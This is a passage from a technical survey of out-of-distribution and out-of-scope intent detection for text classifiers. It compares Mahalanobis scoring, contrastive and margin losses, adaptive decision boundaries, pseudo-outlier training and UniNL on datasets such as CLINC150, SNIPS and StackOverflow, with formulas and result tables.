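Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, kept the fine-tuned encoder and replaced the softmax score with the Mahalanobis score. They tested it on requests to digital assistants, using the CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS datasets. CLINC150, built by Larson and colleagues, has 150 known intents and about 1,000 test requests that fit none of them. They held out some SNIPS intents as OOD. Each cell gives AUROC and FAR95, averaged over ten runs.

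| Dataset | Convolutional network, softmax | Convolutional network, Mahalanobis | RoBERTa, softmax | RoBERTa, Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLINC150 | 94.1% / 24.4% | 95.2% / 27.8% | 97.1% / 12.5% | 98.4% / 7.3% |
| ROSTD | 95.2% / 32.5% | 98.1% / 7.8% | 99.3% / 1.8% | 99.8% / 1.0% |
| SNIPS | 93.7% / 20.2% | 87.1% / 37.8% | 95.3% / 18.2% | 97.6% / 11.2% |

RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score did best on all three, but much of the improvement came from the encoder. On CLINC150, replacing the convolutional network with RoBERTa cut FAR95 by about 12 points, and switching to the Mahalanobis score cut it by another 5. On SNIPS, the Mahalanobis score made the convolutional network considerably worse, so the score also needs a suitable encoder. RoBERTa's gain from the score on SNIPS is uncertain because FAR95 had a standard deviation of about 10 points with either score, largely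 due to which intents were held out.

To explain the gain, Podolskiy and colleagues rewrite the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over principal components, the directions in which ID texts vary around their class means, ordered from most variation to least:

$$d(x) = \min_c \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is how far the text lies from the class mean along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of ID texts in that direction. An offset of 1 adds 1 to the sum where the variance is 1, but 100 where the variance is 0.01, so the low-variance directions can dominate the score.

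This analysis builds on an image experiment in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020), which split the 512 features of a CIFAR-10 classifier into the nine principal components with the most variance and the remaining 503. A simple classifier was 94.1% accurate with either the top nine components or all 512 features, but only 20.5% accurate with the remaining components. The remaining components were better for detecting house numbers, where the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 94.1% on them, 88.1% on the top nine, and 93.9% on all 512. Most of the score's ability to detect house numbers came from components that the classifier barely needed. Measuring distance from one overall mean instead of the class means also gave 93.9%.

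Fine-tuned RoBERTa showed a similar pattern on CLINC150. The class means had nearly the same length and were almost at right angles to each other, and ID requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their own class mean. The ID requests therefore filled roughly as many dimensions as there were classes, and OOD requests stood out in the directions beyond the 150th. Podolskiy and colleagues did not see this contrast in RoBERTa before fine-tuning or in the convolutional network. They concluded that fine-tuning is crucial for detection, although later studies found that it can also harm detection.

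Most of the remaining errors were requests close to a known intent. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". Some apparent errors were labelling mistakes, such as a request for today's weather forecast marked as OOD.

### Two contrastive losses

Podolskiy and colleagues relied on the geometry that ordinary fine-tuning produced. Zhou and colleagues changed the training to make each class more compact, still using only ID texts. They compared two contrastive losses, each added to cross-entropy. Dialogue researchers were applying contrastive training to intents at about the same time.

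The supervised contrastive loss came from earlier work on classification. It takes a batch of M training texts and scales each representation to length 1, giving $z_i$. For text i, P(i) is the set of other texts in the batch with the same label, and A(i) is the set of all other texts in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{scl} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \left(-\log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}}\right)$$

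The fraction is a softmax over texts instead of classes. It approaches 1 when text i is much more similar to p than to any other text in the batch, so training raises similarity within a class and lowers it between classes. The temperature τ, which Zhou and colleagues set to 0.3, controls how sensitive the softmax is to differences in similarity.

They object that the gradient of this loss fades once classes are moderately well separated. Suppose a text has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with one text of its own class and s with one text of another class. Its loss is then $\log(1 + e^{(s-0.9)/0.3})$, and the gradient with respect to s is proportional to $1/(1 + e^{(0.9-s)/0.3})$. That factor is 0.5 when s is also 0.9, but it falls by more than 90%, to 0.047, when s is 0 and the representations of the two texts from different classes are at right angles.

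The margin loss uses squared distances between the original representations $h_i$, without scaling them to length 1. If N(i) is the set of texts in the batch with a different label, its two parts are

$$\mathcal{L}_{pos} = \sum_i \operatorname*{mean}_{p \in P(i)} \, \lVert h_i - h_p \rVert^2$$

and

$$\mathcal{L}_{neg} = \sum_i \operatorname*{mean}_{n \in N(i)} \, \max\left(0,\; \xi - \lVert h_i - h_n \rVert^2\right)$$

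Here "mean" is the average over the set written beneath it, and the full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{margin} = (\mathcal{L}_{pos} + \mathcal{L}_{neg})/(dM)$, where d is the number of dimensions. The first part pulls texts of one class together. The second pushes apart any two texts of different classes whose squared distance is below the margin ξ. A fixed margin would be hard to choose without OOD texts to test it on, so Zhou and colleagues recompute it for every batch as the largest squared distance between two texts of the same class:

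$$\xi = \max_{i} \max_{p \in P(i)} \lVert h_i - h_p \rVert^2$$

In a one-dimensional example, class A has texts at 0 and 2, and class B has texts at 3 and 6. The squared distances within the classes are 4 and 9, so ξ is 9. Of the four pairs that mix the classes, only the texts at 2 and 3 have a squared distance below ξ, which is 1, so the loss pushes only that pair apart. $\mathcal{L}_{pos}$ is 4 + 4 + 9 + 9 = 26, $\mathcal{L}_{neg}$ is 4 + 4 = 8, and the loss is 34/4 = 8.5.

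The loss pushes two texts from different classes apart only while they are closer than the margin, and the push grows with their distance until they reach it. The margin is the largest distance between two texts of the same class, so it shrinks as the classes become tighter. Once all texts from different classes are farther apart than this, the loss only pulls texts of the same class together. It therefore makes classes compact more than it drives them apart, which fits Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that compactness brings the improvement.

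By itself, the margin loss would reach zero if the encoder gave every text the same representation, because ξ would then be zero as well. The cross-entropy term prevents this, since a classifier can't separate identical representations. The joint loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{cont}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{cont}$ is either contrastive loss. Zhou and colleagues chose λ by checking the contrastive loss and classification accuracy on ID validation texts, and used λ = 2 for both losses with RoBERTa.

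### Results on the cross-task benchmark

The benchmark has four ID datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), IMDB (longer film reviews), 20 Newsgroups and TREC-10 (questions sorted into six types). Each serves as OOD data for the others, except that SST-2 and IMDB are never paired because they share labels. Four more datasets (MNLI, RTE, WMT16 and Multi30K) serve only as OOD data. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five random seeds for each setting and tested every form of training with each of four scores. Each cell gives AUROC and FAR95, averaged over the four ID datasets.

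| Score | Cross-entropy only | With supervised contrastive loss | With margin loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 94.1% / 35.0% | 90.4% / 46.3% | 93.0% / 33.7% |
| Energy | 94.0% / 34.7% | 90.5% / 43.5% | 93.9% / 31.0% |
| Cosine similarity | 98.2% / 9.7% | 97.7% / 13.0% | 99.0% / 3.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.5% / 7.3% | 98.3% / 10.5% | 99.5% / 1.7% |

The best combination looks nearly perfect, but most of its improvement over the softmax baseline came from changing the score, not from contrastive training. Replacing the softmax score with Mahalanobis distance cut FAR95 by 28 points, to 7.3, with the same encoder. The margin loss then cut it by another 5.6 points. The supervised contrastive loss made every score worse on average.

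Most of the margin loss's average gain also comes from the SST-2 classifier, whose FAR95 fell from 18.3% to 0.6%. The other three classifiers had less room to improve. The 20 Newsgroups classifier went only from 7.3% to 6.0%, and it did slightly worse on four of its seven OOD datasets.

Accuracy on ID texts changed by no more than 0.3 points. The method also worked with other encoders, cutting the average FAR95 from 21.5% to 8.1% for BERT-base. But BERT-base with the margin loss was no better than RoBERTa-large without it.

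The fading gradient is a plausible reason for the weakness of the supervised contrastive loss, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it directly. They did rule out one alternative, that cosine similarity is a poor measure to train with. The margin loss with cosine distance still had a FAR95 of 3.0% with the Mahalanobis score, compared with 10.5% for the supervised contrastive loss. Raising the temperature, which makes the gradient fade more slowly, would have been a more direct test.

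Zhou and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis score using only the ID validation texts, of which TREC-10 had 545. Subtracting the six class means leaves a covariance matrix with a rank of at most 539, so at least 485 of the representation's 1,024 directions show no variance and the matrix has no ordinary inverse. The researchers used a pseudo-inverse, which gives those directions no weight. An OOD text that differed from a class mean only along those directions would be scored as perfectly in-distribution.

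Later reruns of the margin loss, including one by Zhan and colleagues as a baseline for VI-OOD, found smaller and less consistent gains. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used RoBERTa-base and a similar set of OOD datasets. With the Mahalanobis score, the margin loss cut FAR95 from 48.8% to 29.4% for an SST-2 classifier but raised it from 15.8% to 18.5% for 20 Newsgroups. The smaller encoder doesn't account for the 29.4%, because Zhou and colleagues had reported an average of 2.0% for RoBERTa-base over their four ID datasets, so no single dataset could have exceeded 8%.

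Uppaal and colleagues reran the contrastive method with 20 Newsgroups as ID data and seven OOD datasets. Measured by FAR95, it beat plain cross-entropy on four datasets and lost on three with the Mahalanobis score, but lost on six with the nearest-neighbour score. On Multi30K, its FAR95 was 0.5% with Mahalanobis distance and 85.1% with nearest neighbours. The representation clearly contained the information needed to reject the Multi30K sentences, but only the Mahalanobis score captured it.

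### Held-out classes

Zhou and colleagues also ran a same-domain test on TREC-10 and 20 Newsgroups, holding out one randomly chosen class each time. The table gives AUROC and FAR95 averaged over five trials.

| Training and score | TREC-10 | 20 Newsgroups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy, softmax | 73.7% / 56.5% | 76.4% / 80.7% |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 75.5% / 56.1% | 77.2% / 74.1% |
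| Margin loss, softmax | 64.1% / 66.4% | 74.6% / 82.0% |
| Margin loss, Mahalanobis | 76.6% / 61.3% | 78.5% / 72.7% |

No method reached an AUROC of 80%. For 20 Newsgroups, the best method accepted 6% of texts from other tasks but 73% of texts from the missing subject. The margin loss raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by about one point on each dataset but worsened FAR95 on TREC-10. With five random choices of class and no reported spread, a one-point gain could easily be due to chance.

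Held-out classes are sometimes easier to detect than this. Podolskiy and colleagues got an AUROC of 97.6% on SNIPS, whose seven intents include requests as different as playing music and booking a restaurant. Their results dropped when the split held out only one of two similar intents, searching for film screenings and searching for creative works. 20 Newsgroups has many similar classes, including separate groups for PC and Mac hardware.

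### Why compact classes should help, and when they should not

The argument for contrastive training is that texts from other known classes can stand in for OOD texts. Lang and colleagues summarise the hypothesis that greater differences between classes help the model learn features that also distinguish ID from OOD texts. Compact classes should then leave more empty space where unfamiliar texts can fall.

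However, training improves a Mahalanobis score only if it shrinks the differences among ID texts more than it shrinks the distance from ID to OOD texts. Halving every representation leaves all Mahalanobis distances unchanged because the standard deviations halve too, and the same is true of any invertible linear change. Suppose ID texts have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction and an OOD text lies 3 from the class mean in that direction, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 9. If training halves the standard deviation and the OOD text stays where it is, the squared distance rises to 36. If the OOD text moves in to 1.5, the squared distance is still 9.

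Texts from another task have a good chance of staying away from the class means, because training never pulled similar texts towards one. A post from a held-out Mac hardware group is much less likely to stay away. The encoder has learned to place PC hardware posts close together despite differences in wording and detail, and it will probably place the Mac post near them too. As the PC class becomes tighter, the Mac post may move closer to its centre.

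Image researchers have studied the extreme case, called neural collapse. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) describes it as variation within each class tending to zero while the class means spread out symmetrically. With K classes, the cosine between any two class means, after subtracting the overall mean, approaches −1/(K−1). For 150 classes that is about −0.007, so the near-right angles in fine-tuned RoBERTa are close to what neural collapse would produce.

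Researchers disagree about whether this geometry helps detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) says it separates the classes well, but that the same compression may remove the variety of features needed for generalisation. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue that the danger is greatest when all the training classes share one setting, such as satellite photographs. They expect training to suppress the features of that setting in both OOD and ID images, causing distance scores to fail along with output scores. Their measurements support a milder version of this claim. Under ordinary training, OOD images still varied more than ID images in the suppressed directions in 38 of 40 splits, so some signal usually survived.

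Ray (2026) tested compactness more directly in *Don't Collapse Your Features* by adding centre loss, which pulls each example towards its class mean. A CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC fell from 94.8% to 93.7%, while its accuracy improved. This is weak evidence, because the drop is small and the detector had already trained on other house-number images from the same collection as one of its three test sets. Centre loss also has no term that pushes classes apart. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022) uses one loss to make classes compact and another to increase the distance between them.

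For text, the most useful evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested new classes and new sources separately. With the Mahalanobis score, the margin loss raised the average FAR95 from 33.9% to 37.6% on held-out classes, but cut it from 81.0% to 51.7% when only the source changed. The improvement on new sources is surprising because Zhou and colleagues had designed the loss to detect new classes and considered it acceptable for a model to classify examples of familiar classes from a new source.

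Nearly all of the gain came from SST-2 and IMDB, the two film-review datasets that Zhou and colleagues chose not to pair. With one as ID data and the other as OOD data, FAR95 fell from 91% to 33% in one direction and from 48% to 5% in the other. The RoBERTa classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on SST-2 labelled 92.8% of IMDB reviews correctly, so most of the reviews that the margin loss helps to reject would probably have received the right label.

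## Unknown requests to dialogue systems (2019 to 2022)

A detector can use differences between sources to recognize out-of-distribution text, even when the classes stay the same. These differences are rare in dialogue systems, because unknown requests come from the same users as known ones, in the same short, informal style. In the CLINC150 dataset of Larson and colleagues, the average request is about eight words long. The dataset includes the supported request "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" and the unsupported request "create a contact labeled mom". Both are phone commands that mention mom. They differ only in the intended action, which the encoder must identify from a few words.

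### Building CLINC150

Crowd workers wrote 22,500 requests covering 150 intents in ten areas, such as banking, travel and cooking, plus 1,200 out-of-scope (OOD) requests. Each intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Some of the out-of-scope requests came from workers who tried to write for a known intent but produced something that fitted none. Workers wrote others from prompts based on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the requests written to be out of scope actually were, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them.

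Larson and colleagues lowercased all the text, removed final punctuation and kept each worker's supported requests within a single split, so a classifier can't score higher by recognising one worker's phrasing. They also criticise tests that use held-out classes, because the OOD texts in those tests form a few coherent groups, while real users ask for all sorts of things. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), which sorts texts into categories with language models, still uses the dataset and keeps the out-of-scope requests as a "none" class, although two earlier studies of the same kind had discarded them.

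In the first results, BERT used a 151st class trained on 100 out-of-scope examples. It assigned 96.9% of supported requests to the right intent but caught only 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. A threshold on the softmax probability caught 52.3%. With 250 out-of-scope training examples, BERT's 151st class caught 59.2%, and the best of the seven systems caught 66.0%. Imbalance was part of the problem, since there were only 100 out-of-scope examples to 15,000 supported requests. When the researchers halved the supported training data, all seven classifiers caught more out-of-scope requests, though sometimes only slightly more.

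These figures are much worse than those of Podolskiy and colleagues, whose RoBERTa classifier, using a softmax score, wrongly accepted only 12.5% of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests. RoBERTa is a stronger encoder, but the threshold probably matters too. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best overall result on a validation set with 30 supported requests for every unsupported one, and that imbalance favours a lenient threshold.

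### What an F1 score means here

Most of the later dialogue studies report F1 at one threshold instead of AUROC. For unknown requests, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected requests that are unknown) and recall (the share of unknown requests that the system rejects). This score depends heavily on how common unknown requests are in the test set.

Researchers usually train on a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents and treat the rest as unknown. With 25% of CLINC150's intents known, about 80% of the test requests are unknown, so a system that rejected everything would detect unknown requests with a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 89%. On the original split, where 1,000 of the 5,500 test requests are unknown, the same system would have an F1 of 31%. An F1 of 88% can therefore be unimpressive in the first setting and excellent in the second. The F1 on known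 intents helps identify a system that rejects everything, because such a system scores zero on it.

A fixed threshold can also fail when few classes are known. In *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*, Lin and Xu (2019) compared their method with a softmax baseline that rejects any request whose highest probability is below 0.5. On SNIPS with 25% of its seven intents known, the baseline had an F1 of 0.0. With at most two known classes, the higher probability can never fall below 0.5, so the baseline could not reject anything.

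### Margins between classes

Lin and Xu's own method changes both the training and the score. They trained a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads in both directions, with a large-margin cosine loss borrowed from face recognition. It scales the representation and each class's weight vector to length 1, so that the logit for class j depends only on the angle $\theta_{j,i}$ between them. It then subtracts a margin m from the right class's cosine:

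$$\mathcal{L}_{LMC} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_{y_i,i}-m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_{y_i,i}-m)}+\sum_{j\neq y_i} e^{s\cos\theta_{j,i}}}$$

Lin and Xu set the scale s to 30 and the margin to 0.35. Suppose a text has a cosine of 0.8 with its own class and 0.5 with the only other class. Without the margin, its loss is log(1 + e⁻⁹), or about 0.0001, so further training on it has almost no effect. With the margin, the loss is log(1 + e^1.5), or about 1.70, so training keeps moving the text towards its own class.

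For detection they used the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a text's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. If $N_k(x)$ is the set of its k nearest neighbours,

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{|N_k(x)|}\sum_{b \in N_k(x)} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}(b)}{\mathrm{lrd}(x)}$$

where lrd, the local density, is 1 divided by the average distance to the neighbours. (The distance to a neighbour b never counts as less than b's distance to its own k-th neighbour, which steadies the measure inside dense clusters.) A text that lies 3 away from neighbours whose own neighbours are 1 away gets a factor of 3. An ordinary text gets about 1.

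On SNIPS with half the intents known, F1 on unknown requests was 84.1%, compared with 69.4% for ordinary softmax training with the same outlier detector. On ATIS, a collection of flight-booking requests, F1 rose only from 61.8% to 63.4%. Lin and Xu explain that SNIPS intents come from different domains, while ATIS intents all concern flights and overlap in meaning.

The margin's advantage largely disappeared with a different encoder. In *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with BERT on four datasets and three shares of known intents. Ordinary softmax training gave the higher unknown-request F1 in ten of the twelve settings. On CLINC150 with 25% of intents known, it scored 83.0%, compared with 75.6% for the margin. BERT's pre-training may already provide much of the separation that a BiLSTM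 has to learn from the margin.

### Supervised contrastive training

Zeng, He and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained the encoder with the supervised contrastive loss that Zhou and colleagues also tested, and then fine-tuned it with cross-entropy. Their addition was a way of making extra examples without rewriting any text. They shift the input vectors by a small step in the direction that most increases the classification loss:

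$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad g = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{CE}$$

The shifted copy keeps its label and serves as a positive example.

These copies matter because the main experiments used batches of 50 texts from 150 intents. If the batches are random, about 72% of texts have no other text of their own intent in the batch, so without a copy the loss would have nothing to pull those texts towards.

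With BERT and a Mahalanobis score, F1 on CLINC150's out-of-scope requests rose from 66.2% to 68.0%. The gain was larger when labels were scarce, with a BiLSTM's F1 rising from 42.2% to 50.1% on 10% of the training data. The BiLSTM's F1 also depended on the order of training. It was 65.2% with cross-entropy alone, 67.7% with contrastive training first, 67.3% with both losses at once, and 63.4% with contrastive training last.

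Zhou and colleagues found the opposite on their cross-task benchmark, where this loss made every score worse on average. Training order can't explain the disagreement, because Zeng and colleagues also saw an improvement when they trained with both losses at once. CLINC150 has many more classes, some of them very similar, so a loss that separates classes may help more there. Zeng and colleagues did not include the margin loss that Zhou and colleagues preferred in their comparison.

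### A ball around each intent

A detector also needs a rule for where a known class ends. *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (Zhang, Xu and Lin, 2020) introduces ADB, which learns a spherical boundary for each class. Unlike the method in the margin-loss paper, ADB fine-tunes BERT with ordinary cross-entropy, freezing all but the last layer. It takes the mean representation $c_k$ of each class as the centre of a ball, then learns the ball's radius $\Delta_k$. ADB labels a request unknown if it falls outside every ball, and otherwise assigns it to the class with the nearest centre.

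The radius should be wide enough to hold the known requests but no wider. The boundary loss charges for the gap between each text's distance and the radius, whichever is larger:

$$\mathcal{L}_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big|\, \lVert z_i - c_{y_i} \rVert - \Delta_{y_i} \Big|$$

Every text outside the ball pushes the radius outwards, and every text inside pushes it inwards with equal force. If five texts lie at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 from the centre, the loss is smallest at a radius of 3, the median. A median radius would leave half of each class outside the ball, but Zhang and colleagues write that the learned balls surround most known requests. Their scores support this. With 75% of CLINC150's intents known, F1 on the known intents was 88.6%, which would be impossible if the system rejected half of the known requests. The balls must have held far more than half of the known test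 requests, and the formula alone does not explain why.

With 25% of classes known, ADB reached 86.7% overall accuracy on StackOverflow, a collection of question titles on 20 programming subjects, compared with 47.8% for Lin and Xu's method. On CLINC150, the figures were 87.6% and 81.4%. Shrinking or enlarging the learned radii made the results worse. Since ADB uses ordinary fine-tuning, a representation trained without any special loss evidently held enough information to reject most unknown StackOverflow titles, and earlier methods' decision rules failed to use much of it.

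### Invented outliers

Zhan and colleagues, three of whom later proposed VI-OOD, removed the threshold. They trained a classifier with K+1 outputs, the last for unknown requests. For that last class they created two kinds of pseudo-outliers as training examples, whereas Larson's 151st class had needed real out-of-scope requests.

For hard ones, they mix the representations of two training requests from different classes:

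$$h^{oos} = \theta h_\beta + (1-\theta) h_\alpha, \qquad \theta \sim U(0,1)$$

Mixing happens in the representation, so nobody has to write a sentence that is half "block my card" and half "play some jazz". For easy ones, they borrow sentences from unrelated datasets, as in outlier exposure, but assign them to the extra class instead of asking for equal probabilities across the known ones. With τ as a temperature, set to 0.1, and $\phi_j$ as the classifier's logit for class j, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy over known texts and pseudo-outliers together:

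$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(h_i,c_i) \in D} \log \frac{e^{\phi_{c_i}(h_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+1} e^{\phi_j(h_i)/\tau}}$$

Each batch has about four mixtures and one borrowed sentence per known request. BERT trains alongside the classifier, so it can rearrange the known classes to leave room for the mixtures between them.

The table shows F1 on unknown requests for CLINC150.

| Pseudo-outliers in training | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
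| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borrowed sentences only | 36.9% | 28.8% | 48.3% |
| Mixtures only | 87.8% | 85.0% | 80.4% |
| Both | 92.4% | 90.3% | 86.3% |

With a quarter of the intents known, mixtures alone score just below the 89% that rejecting everything would score. Both kinds together score above 89%, with an F1 of 80.4% on the known intents.

Borrowed sentences alone worked poorly, which agrees with an early experiment by Larson and colleagues. They trained a separate classifier to tell supported requests from unsupported ones, and either reduced the number of supported examples or added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the unsupported ones. Adding Wikipedia sentences gave higher recall than reducing the supported examples for a convolutional network (39.7% versus 25.6%), but lower recall for BERT (40.4% versus 46.5%). The classifier may have learned a superficial cue, as can happen in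 outlier exposure.

Still, the source of the borrowed sentences hardly mattered once mixtures were included. Zhan and colleagues tried film and business reviews together with encyclopaedia questions, then banking requests, then programming questions, and accuracy on CLINC150 changed by less than one point. The banking result is a little surprising, because CLINC150 has its own banking intents and some of the "outliers" presumably matched them.

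### What pseudo-outliers assume

The method makes no assumption about the shape of the known classes, but it relies on Zhan and colleagues' hypothesis that real outliers are either close to the known requests or far from them and unrelated. The mixtures add a stronger assumption, because they fill only the space between pairs of known requests.

In the earlier two-feature example, the classes have means of (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and the strange text lies at (2, 3). An equal mixture of the two means is (0, 0), an ordinary position for a known text. Mixtures vary even less along the second feature than the known texts do, so almost none comes near (2, 3). Training on them would teach the classifier to reject some known texts but would not help it detect the strange one. In practice the encoder can move the known texts away from (0, 0), but training still doesn't push it to preserve the second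 feature unless the borrowed sentences happen to differ along it.

Unknown requests that resemble a single known intent pose a different difficulty. "Read my friend's text message" is close to the intent for sending a message, but may not lie between that intent and any other. Mixtures with θ near 0 or 1 are close to individual known requests, but some fall inside the known class and are therefore mislabeled. Accuracy dropped significantly when Zhan and colleagues raised the number of mixtures to 5,000 for every 100 known banking requests, and they suspect that mislabeled mixtures were the cause.

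A comparison with the published ADB results suggests that the assumption suits some datasets better than others. The pseudo-outlier classifier has the higher unknown-request F1 on CLINC150 at all three shares of known intents, though by only half a point when 25% of intents are known. ADB is ahead in all six settings on StackOverflow and BANKING77, by as much as 16 points. The two sets of results come from separate papers, so the smaller differences may be due to details of the set-up. CLINC150 covers ten domains and includes many kinds of out-of-scope requests, while the other two datasets each cover one domain, where a held-out class may closely resemble a known one.

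### Training without intent labels

All these methods require training requests labeled by intent, so a company with a large log of unlabeled requests could not use them. In *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without any In-Domain Labels* (2021), Jin, Gao and colleagues replaced the labels with unsupervised clustering, which groups similar requests, and combined it with contrastive training. They found that this beat likelihood-based detection and could compete with the best methods that use labels.

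Clustering can work because detection depends on which parts of the representation space known requests occupy, not on the names of the intents. But clusters may reflect topic or wording instead of intent. A cluster of requests about cards could contain several supported intents, and an unsupported request about cards could be mistaken for a known one because it falls in the same cluster.

### UniNL

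By 2022 researchers could combine any of several losses with any of several scores. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2022) argued in *UniNL* that the two were often mismatched. The local outlier factor depends on a text's neighbourhood, but the large-margin cosine loss doesn't specifically train neighbourhoods. The Mahalanobis score assumes Gaussian classes, which neither cross-entropy nor supervised contrastive training guarantees. UniNL is a unified framework because its loss and its score both depend on nearest neighbours.

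For each text in a batch, the loss finds the set $N_k(i)$ of its k nearest neighbours, whatever their class. Neighbours of the same class are positives, and the rest are negatives:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KNCL} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|N_k(i)|} \sum_{\substack{j \in N_k(i) \\ y_j = y_i}} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in N_k(i)} e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

Unlike the supervised contrastive loss, which pulls on every same-class text in the batch, this loss is unaffected by distant texts of the same class. An intent for lost cards can therefore contain separate groups of requests about theft and forgetfulness, as long as neither group has neighbours from other intents. Once all of a text's neighbours share its class, raising all their similarities to it by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the formula doesn't push the group to collapse into a point. The loss also does nothing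 for a text whose neighbours all belong to other classes, because the inner sum is empty. The implementation adds altered copies of texts, made in the same way as Zeng's, which should make that case less common.

Mou and colleagues train with this loss for 100 epochs (passes through the data), then with cross-entropy for 10. The score is a variant of the k-nearest-neighbour score that averages the distances to all k neighbours instead of taking only the k-th:

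$$S(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(x)} \lVert z - z_j \rVert$$

Here a higher score means the input is more OOD. Both the loss and the score use k = 5. The threshold is the value that gives the highest F1 on known intents in the validation data.

Their main experiment tests every combination of three ways to train a BiLSTM and four scores. Cross-entropy training gives the worst results with all four scores. The table gives F1 on the out-of-scope requests of the full CLINC150 dataset, where rejecting every request would score 31%.

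| Score | Cross-entropy only | Supervised contrastive loss first | Neighbourhood loss first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 54.9% | 59.6% | 67.0% |
| Local outlier factor | 58.8% | 61.8% | 66.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 65.2% | 67.7% | 70.4% |
| Average neighbour distance | 72.3% | 74.2% | 76.5% |

UniNL (bottom right cell) beat the previous best method, supervised contrastive training with a Mahalanobis score, by 8.9 points. The neighbourhood loss barely reduced accuracy on known intents. With BERT, UniNL reached 78.9%, compared with 76.5% for ADB and 76.4% for KNN-contrastive learning, a similar loss that another group published the same year. UniNL also led on BANKING77 and StackOverflow, though only by 74.5% to 74.2% when 75% of StackOverflow's classes were known.

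The neighbour score was also fast, taking 0.46 seconds for the whole test set, compared with 6.5 seconds for the Mahalanobis score and 105 seconds for the local outlier factor. The choice of k made little difference for the score, but the loss needed a larger k when the batch was small.

### Does the loss have to match the score?

Compared with supervised contrastive training, the neighbourhood loss added 7.3 points with the softmax score, 4.5 with the local outlier factor, 2.7 with the Mahalanobis score and only 2.4 with the neighbour score. Mou and colleagues credit the improvement to the match between loss and score, but if they are right, the gain should be largest with the neighbour score.

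Changing the score first accounts for 6.5 points of the 8.9-point gain, and then changing the loss adds 2.4. In the reverse order, the loss adds 2.7 points and the score adds 6.2. The combined gain is 0.3 points smaller than the sum of the gains from making each change alone, whereas a match between the loss and the score would have made it larger. On the smaller version of CLINC150, with half the training data, the combined gain is 0.02 points larger than the sum. About 70% of the improvement came from the score and the rest from a somewhat stronger loss.

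F1 points may be harder to gain near the top of the table, which could hide a small bonus. But the paper's direct evidence for a match between training and score is also weak. The neighbour score separates known from unknown requests better than the Mahalanobis score after neighbourhood training, but it also does so after the other two kinds of training, and its advantage is largest, at 7.1 points, after plain cross-entropy.

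An ablation of the training order supports the same conclusion. Using the neighbour score throughout, Mou and colleagues got 60.3% with the neighbourhood loss alone, which matches that score most closely, and 73.3% with cross-entropy alone. (Their main table has 72.3% for what appears to be the same set-up.) Using both losses at once gave 73.2%, and cross-entropy followed by the neighbourhood loss gave 72.6%. Only the neighbourhood loss followed by cross-entropy improved on cross-entropy alone, reaching 76.5%. The neighbourhood loss is therefore useful before cross-entropy training but does not replace it well. Mou and colleagues also showed that the loss makes OOD requests less similar to their nearest known requests, but that should help any score based on distance.

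### A new test in 2026

Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, compared several of these methods with a much simpler one. Their method encodes requests with MiniLM, a frozen sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, then divides each intent into two clusters and draws a boundary around each cluster. The radius is the mean distance of the cluster's training requests from its centre plus λ standard deviations, with distances scaled by the variance in each dimension. The decision rule is much like ADB's, except that each intent has two balls instead of one.

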